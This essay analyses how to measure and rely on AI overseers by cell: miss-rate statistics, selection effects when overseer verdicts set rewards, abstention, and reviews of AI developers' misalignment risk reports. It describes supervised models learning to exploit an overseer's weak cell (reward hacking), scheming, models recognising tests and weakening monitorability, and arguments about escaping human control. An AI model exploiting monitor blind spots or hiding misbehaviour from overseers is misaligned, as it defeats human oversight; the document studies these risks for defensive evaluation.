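Where people already review the work, the easiest way to collect cases is to run the overseer on the same outputs, without showing the reviewers its verdicts, and compare the results. This method doesn't count faults that the reviewers miss. Suppose that out of 100 faults, people miss five and the overseer misses ten, including the same five. The comparison covers only the 95 faults that people caught, so the overseer's miss rate appears to be 5.3% instead of 10%. Some of the outputs therefore need a more thorough check than the usual review.

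### Borrowing evidence from other cells

An overseer's results in one cell help predict its results in others, but testing each cell in isolation ignores this information. IRT can use other overseers' verdicts to estimate how hard the faults in each cell are to catch, and then predict a new overseer's miss rate in every cell from a single estimate of its ability on faulty work. Demand levels from ADeLe could also be used to predict miss rates, even in a cell with no test cases.

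The gain in precision can be large. Suppose a tester has 300 faulty cases, 15 in each of 20 equally difficult cells, and the overseer misses about 10% of them. If the IRT model is right and the difficulties are known, the 95% interval for the miss rate in any cell runs from about 7% to 14%. An interval based only on the 15 cases in one cell, with one miss among them, would run from 0.2% to 32%.

The narrower interval is justified only if the overseer fits the pattern. If the overseer misses 10% of faults in 19 cells and 60% in the last, the IRT model will still predict a miss rate close to 10% for the last cell. More test cases from the other 19 would narrow the interval without making the prediction more accurate.

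A compromise is to count the prediction as if it were a certain number of past cases, *k*, and combine it with the cell's own results:

estimated miss rate = (*k* × predicted rate + misses) / (*k* + cases tested)

Suppose the predicted rate is 10% and *k* is 20. If the overseer misses nine of 15 faults in the odd cell, the estimate is 11/35, or 31%. This is well below the true rate of 60% but above the break-even rate of 20%, so the cell correctly goes to people. If the tester had tried only three faults there and the overseer had missed two, the estimate would be 4/23, or 17%. The cell would then go to the overseer, which would cost $60 per output instead of $20.

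The right value of *k* depends on how far the overseer's results in other cells stray from their predictions. A very uneven overseer needs a small *k*, so borrowing saves the least testing for the models that most need to be tested. If 19 cells fit the pattern closely and the twentieth does not, the 19 will suggest a large *k*, which is wrong for the twentieth. Testing a minimum number of cases in every cell is a sensible precaution, with more where the estimate is close to the break-even rate or a missed fault would be very harmful.

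### What to do about an inconsistent pattern

A strongly negative l_z shows that the overseer's verdicts do not fit the predictions the tester wants to rely on. The tester should then borrow less from other cells and test more. The problem may lie in the test, so the tester should not reject the overseer on this evidence alone.

Each verdict's contribution to l_z shows which cells are responsible for its value. The tester can check the supposedly correct verdicts in those cells first, then draw new cases from them, because chance alone can make some cells look bad. If an overseer's true miss rate is 10% in all 20 cells and each has 15 faulty cases, there is a 68% chance that it will miss at least four in at least one cell. Judging that cell by the same 15 cases would overestimate its miss rate.

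An inconsistent overseer may even be the better choice. In the earlier comparison of two overseers with the same estimated ability, the inconsistent one missed 34% of the hard faults and the consistent one missed 50%. If an expert charges $35 to review a hard case and the other costs are as before, the break-even miss rate is 40%, so only the inconsistent overseer qualifies for the hard cases.

A model with an ordinary l_z should still take the minimum test in each cell, because l_z hardly changes when a model is uniformly lenient or has weaknesses that many other models share.

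### When training favours the weak cells

All of these calculations take the mix of faults as given, which assumes that the overseer's verdicts don't influence what the supervised model produces. That assumption is unreasonable when the verdicts set rewards, or when someone keeps generating outputs until the overseer accepts one.

Suppose an overseer misses 5% of faults in every cell except one, where it misses 90%. If that weak cell at first contains 1% of the faults, the overseer's overall miss rate is 5.9%. Suppose also that in each round of training, the supervised model produces each kind of fault in proportion to how often the overseer accepted it in the previous round.

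| Rounds of training | Weak cell's share of faults | Overall miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 6% |
| 1 | 15% | 18% |
| 2 | 77% | 70% |
| 3 | 98% | 89% |

The overseer has not become any worse in any cell. The average has changed because training removed the faults that it could catch.

This need not cause serious harm. If the overseer accepts 95% of sound outputs and training favours those in the same way, the faulty share of all outputs falls from 2% to about 0.02% over the three rounds. The risk is greatest on hard tasks, where sound work is difficult to produce. Suppose an honest attempt is accepted 30% of the time and an attempt that exploits the weak cell is accepted 90% of the time. The odds of an exploit then triple in each round. If one attempt in 1,000 is an exploit at the start, more than two-thirds are exploits after seven rounds. This may be why accuracy eventually fell in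 the Gemini experiment.

A low average miss rate is therefore weak evidence that an overseer should set rewards. The cells where the overseer's miss rate is highest matter much more, including rare ones that a test based on ordinary work would hardly sample. The cost rule still applies, but with the fault rate that training produces. If a cell's fault rate rises from 2% to 20%, the break-even miss rate in the first example falls from 20% to 6.5%.

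### Reliability that users cannot see

Gans drew the bridge example from an economic model in which uneven competence is a problem of information. Tasks lie along a line, and the AI knows the right answer at scattered points, on average λ per unit of length. The right answer changes along the line as a Brownian motion, a random path on which the difference between the answers at two points has a variance equal to the distance between the points. The AI fills each gap by drawing a straight line between the known answers on either side.

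For a task at distance *L* from the nearest known point on one side and *R* from the nearest on the other, the expected squared error is *LR* / (*L* + *R*). This error is zero at a known point and largest in the middle of a gap. The user gains 1 − error/*q* from relying on the answer and nothing from ignoring it, where *q* is high when little is at stake or answers are easy to check.

The average error across a gap of length *X* is *X*/6. Gaps have an average length of 1/λ, but a randomly chosen task is more likely to fall in a long gap, so the gap around it has an average length of 2/λ. Users therefore experience an average error of 1/(3λ), twice the error in a gap of average length. A user who cannot tell good regions from bad ones should rely on the AI only if *q* is at least 1/(3λ).

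When λ = 1 and *q* = 1/4, relying on every answer gives an average payoff of −1/3, so this user should not use the AI at all. But the error is below 1/4 on about half of all tasks, and a user who could identify those tasks would gain by using the AI for them. Testing by cell is meant to give an overseer's users some of this information.

Gans also argues that learning where a model is reliable is slow when tasks differ in many ways or reliability changes abruptly between similar tasks. This makes it hard to decide how broad the cells should be. A broad cell can contain both strong and weak regions, so even a well-measured miss rate can be another misleading average. Narrow cells need more testing, and 200 cells with 100 faulty cases each would need 20,000 faulty cases. Gans's model shows why it is valuable to know where an AI model is reliable, but not how narrow the cells should be for a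 real overseer.

### Abstention and human review

An overseer that can return "unsure" may be usable even in a weak cell, provided it is unsure about the outputs it would otherwise misjudge. For example, in the cell where it misses 30% of faults, it might abstain on 20% of the outputs and leave those for people to review.

| Which outputs the overseer abstains on | Human fees | Faults the overseer misses | Faults people miss | Total per output |
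|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $30 | $0 | $30 |
| A random 20% | $3 | $24 | $1 | $28 |
| A 20% that includes two-thirds of the faults it would have missed, and no others | $3 | $10 | $1 | $14 |

An overseer that abstains at random does hardly better than one that never abstains, and it still costs more than having humans review everything. Well-chosen abstentions make it cheaper than human review. The evidence on whether models can choose well is mixed. Akimitsu's models could pick out the hardest quarter of problems but judged the rest poorly, whereas the best models in Yang and Wang's study rejected every impossible problem in one set. Testers should measure an overseer's abstentions, as they do its verdicts, by counting how many of the cases it would have missed are ones it abstains on.

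People can also impose abstention by not assigning a model any tasks from certain cells. Morris and colleagues suggest a middle option, in which a model that is weak at a skill declines the task and recommends another model that has the skill. They also propose giving agents jaggedness profiles so that an agent can choose the right model for each part of a job. For choosing an overseer, a table of miss rates by cell would be more useful than these profiles.

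If the overseer never sees outputs from a withheld cell, nobody will notice when a new version becomes good at checking them, and the cell may stay withheld unnecessarily. Letting the overseer judge these outputs, without anyone acting on its verdicts, requires few resources and provides ongoing evidence of how well it checks them.

Sending a weak cell's outputs to people helps only if people check them better than the overseer does. The 5% human miss rate in the example is an assumption, and human reviewers have weak cells too. If they miss 40% of the faults in some cell, human review costs $55 per output, and even the overseer that misses 30% is cheaper. Scalable oversight is meant to address this situation. If an output in that cell is worth only $20 to the developer, neither option is good enough, and the best decision is to keep the supervised model off that work until someone finds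 a better way to check it.

### Can strengths make up for weaknesses?

The cost rule applies to jobs that people can divide into separate verdicts. Some proposals would hand over much more. In *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety organisation, discusses giving AIs virtually all the work of making successor models safe, managing other risks and deciding strategy. He expects that developers will eventually need to defer to AI on more and more decisions to stay competitive, and that beyond some level of capability they could no longer contain a model that was working against them.

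Greenblatt assumes that people have separately ruled out scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers. Even then, the model must be able to automate AI research before people defer to it. It must also be good at solving messy conceptual problems, anticipating safety issues and making strategic decisions where feedback is poor. Companies may have little commercial reason to develop these last three abilities, so Greenblatt proposes improving them deliberately. The aim is to be able to defer to a model only slightly more capable than the minimum needed, because more capable models are harder to align and control.

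By the essay's standard, a model can have weaknesses as long as its strengths compensate for them, and people can fill some of the gaps. They might keep control of strategy, for example, while deferring to the model on other tasks.

An overseer's strengths can compensate for its weaknesses within a cell. One that reads code badly may still catch a fault by running the program, and its miss rate will reflect this. Compensation between cells is much less plausible. Catching every fault in short programs does not make up for missing faults in long ones, unless people can send the long ones elsewhere. Greenblatt acknowledges that people may become too slow to fill the gaps, and that improving one ability usually makes another the bottleneck.

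Greenblatt also hopes that the first models trusted this way would improve their own alignment and judgement and those of their successors, so they need not be perfect at the start. He tentatively puts the chance of this working above 90% if a model starts out good enough and there is a small or moderate lead over other risks, such as one month. But he says nobody really knows how good the start would have to be. His target is the level of top human experts in safety research, and it is hard to see how a test could show that a model had reached it on tasks where experts disagree about the right answer.

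Morris and colleagues raise the possibility that uneven capabilities offer some protection against loss of human control. A very uneven system may be a specialist that cannot carry out a complicated plan across several fields without human help, which arguably makes it less likely to escape control than a more even one. They also worry that a system with superhuman skill in one area and little common sense might pursue a narrow goal without anticipating the consequences. They present neither possibility as established and call for empirical research.

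Simple arithmetic supports the first idea up to a point. If a model succeeds 99% of the time at nine stages of a ten-stage plan but only 10% of the time at the other, the whole plan succeeds about 9% of the time. If a person or another model takes over the weak stage and always succeeds, the figure rises to about 91%. The weakness therefore offers protection only while nobody else covers that stage, and agents that can call on other models may cover it routinely. The argument also applies only to the supervised model, because gaps in an overseer's competence make it easier for a dangerous plan to go unnoticed.

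### Work that nobody can mark reliably

Every calculation so far requires faulty cases whose correct verdict is known, but people cannot supply such cases for some of the most important work. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) examines plans in which AI agents take over more and more of the research on keeping their successors safe. That research would produce an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next model is not scheming.

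Some of the work is "crisp", meaning that it has clear criteria for success, such as writing code for an experiment. But the overall assessment also involves tasks that have no clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One is deciding how well a result in an artificial test predicts behaviour in real use. Another is combining many pieces of evidence that share the same assumptions.

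Their central claim is that the assessment could be badly wrong even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. Training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice, so the remaining ones are concentrated where reviewers are least likely to look. This is the selection effect from the table of training rounds, with people as the overseers. Agents may also make mistakes that no human researcher would, such as putting a test for scheming in a file whose name reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. Because the agents share training data and often weights, their errors are also likely to be more correlated than those of human researchers.

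An assessment that combines several studies can also be overconfident even if none of the studies contains a mistake. Suppose three studies each support the conclusion that a model is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being misleading. If those chances are independent, all three mislead 0.1% of the time. But if half of each study's 10% comes from an assumption they all share, all three mislead about 5% of the time, and an assessment that treated them as independent would understate that risk by a factor of about 50.

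Human research has these problems too, and Bowkis and colleagues accept that science has usually corrected its errors through repeated attempts. They argue that correction could come too late here, because an overoptimistic assessment might lead a developer to deploy a dangerous model before anyone finds the mistake. The paper presents an argument with illustrations and does not measure how often agents make undetected errors or how strongly those errors are correlated. It still identifies a limit on testing by cell, because when experts cannot mark the cases reliably, an overseer's measured miss rate partly reflects how often it agrees with their mistakes.

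Bowkis and colleagues suggest that developers could either train agents on easier tasks and predict how well the skill carries over to harder ones, or use scalable oversight to break hard judgements into parts that people can check. They think both approaches have serious unsolved problems, and that existing methods such as debate have no good way to combine correlated evidence. Until these problems are solved, a cautious developer could delegate the parts with clear right answers, cell by cell, and keep people responsible for the overall judgement. People also make mistakes on the parts without clear answers, but relying on a model's verdict there would give developers extra confidence that no test could justify.

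### What a present-day judgement depends on

Decisions about the most serious risks currently depend on long arguments, with measurements as only part of the evidence. For a catastrophe, nobody has a fault rate or a price to put into the cost rule. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases its case on misalignment on eight claims, including that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. The report also describes automated monitoring of the models' use within the company. It acknowledges, among other limitations, that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes and that relevant abilities might change suddenly as models grow.

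Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that case for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was indeed low as of July 2026, but they based this mainly on the limits of the models' capabilities, and much less on the safeguards or on alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

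The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact the text, though it did neither. METR had much more access for a second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), in which it again agreed that the risk was low. METR also considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research. Outsiders cannot fully check this work, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for the accompanying *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026). Anthropic said it did so because the material could help other developers move faster.

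The argument that a model is safe because its capabilities are limited becomes less secure as models get stronger, so more of the safety case has to depend on monitoring, and therefore on overseers. Limits are also hard to establish when a model's capabilities are uneven. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, but it sometimes misread nuanced instructions, and it chose poor measures of success on an open-ended research task. METR could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities with these tasks. The weaknesses may have kept the model from automating long research projects, but a developer could remove them in the next version without anyone outside knowing in advance.

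### Retesting after a change

A measured miss rate applies to a particular overseer, with its prompt and tools, checking a particular model's work. A change to the overseer or the supervised model can make the rate outdated, and the two kinds of change need different tests.

If only the overseer has changed, the tester can run the new version on the old cases, which makes a decline easier to detect than new cases would. Suppose the old version missed ten of 100 faults and the new one misses the same ten and ten more. If the new version were no worse, all ten changes would be for the worse only about once in 1,000 times. If each version were tested on a different set of 100 faults, a gap as large as ten misses against 20 would occur by chance about once in 40 times. The tester should still add some new cases, because the old ones may be in the training data. Running a smaller version of this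 test regularly can also reveal unannounced changes to a hosted model.

If the supervised model has changed, the old cases can show only that the overseer still catches the old model's mistakes. The tester needs examples of the new model's mistakes, which may be fewer, harder to catch and in different cells. The new model may also be harder to oversee for other reasons. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute reports from its pre-release tests that several of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaving models are weakening.

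Retesting has to keep up with frequent releases. METR (2026) published an assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 only 12 weeks after its assessment of Mythos 5. The later assessment relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and on a few of METR's own tests over ten working days. A full test of an overseer, with 100 new faults in each of 20 cells, would be difficult to repeat at that pace. Evaluators can reduce the work by counting the old results as a limited number of past cases, as they do with predictions from other cells, and using a smaller number after a bigger change.

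Developers can also decide in advance which changes would require them to reassess an overseer. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic argued that its assessment of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 also applied to future models within a specified scope. For an overseer, developers might require a new assessment if it is given a new model to supervise, if its verdicts are used for training, or if its tools change.

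Spot checks between tests give limited information because few accepted outputs contain faults. With a 2% fault rate and a 10% miss rate, only about one accepted output in 490 contains a fault. A reviewer would have to examine about 4,900 accepted outputs to find ten missed faults, at a cost of more than $70,000. Planting known faults in the live work gives a faster warning, even if they are not quite like the supervised model's own mistakes. After a warning or a change outside the agreed scope, people can take back the cells with the least margin below the break-even rate and leave the others with the overseer while the new test runs.
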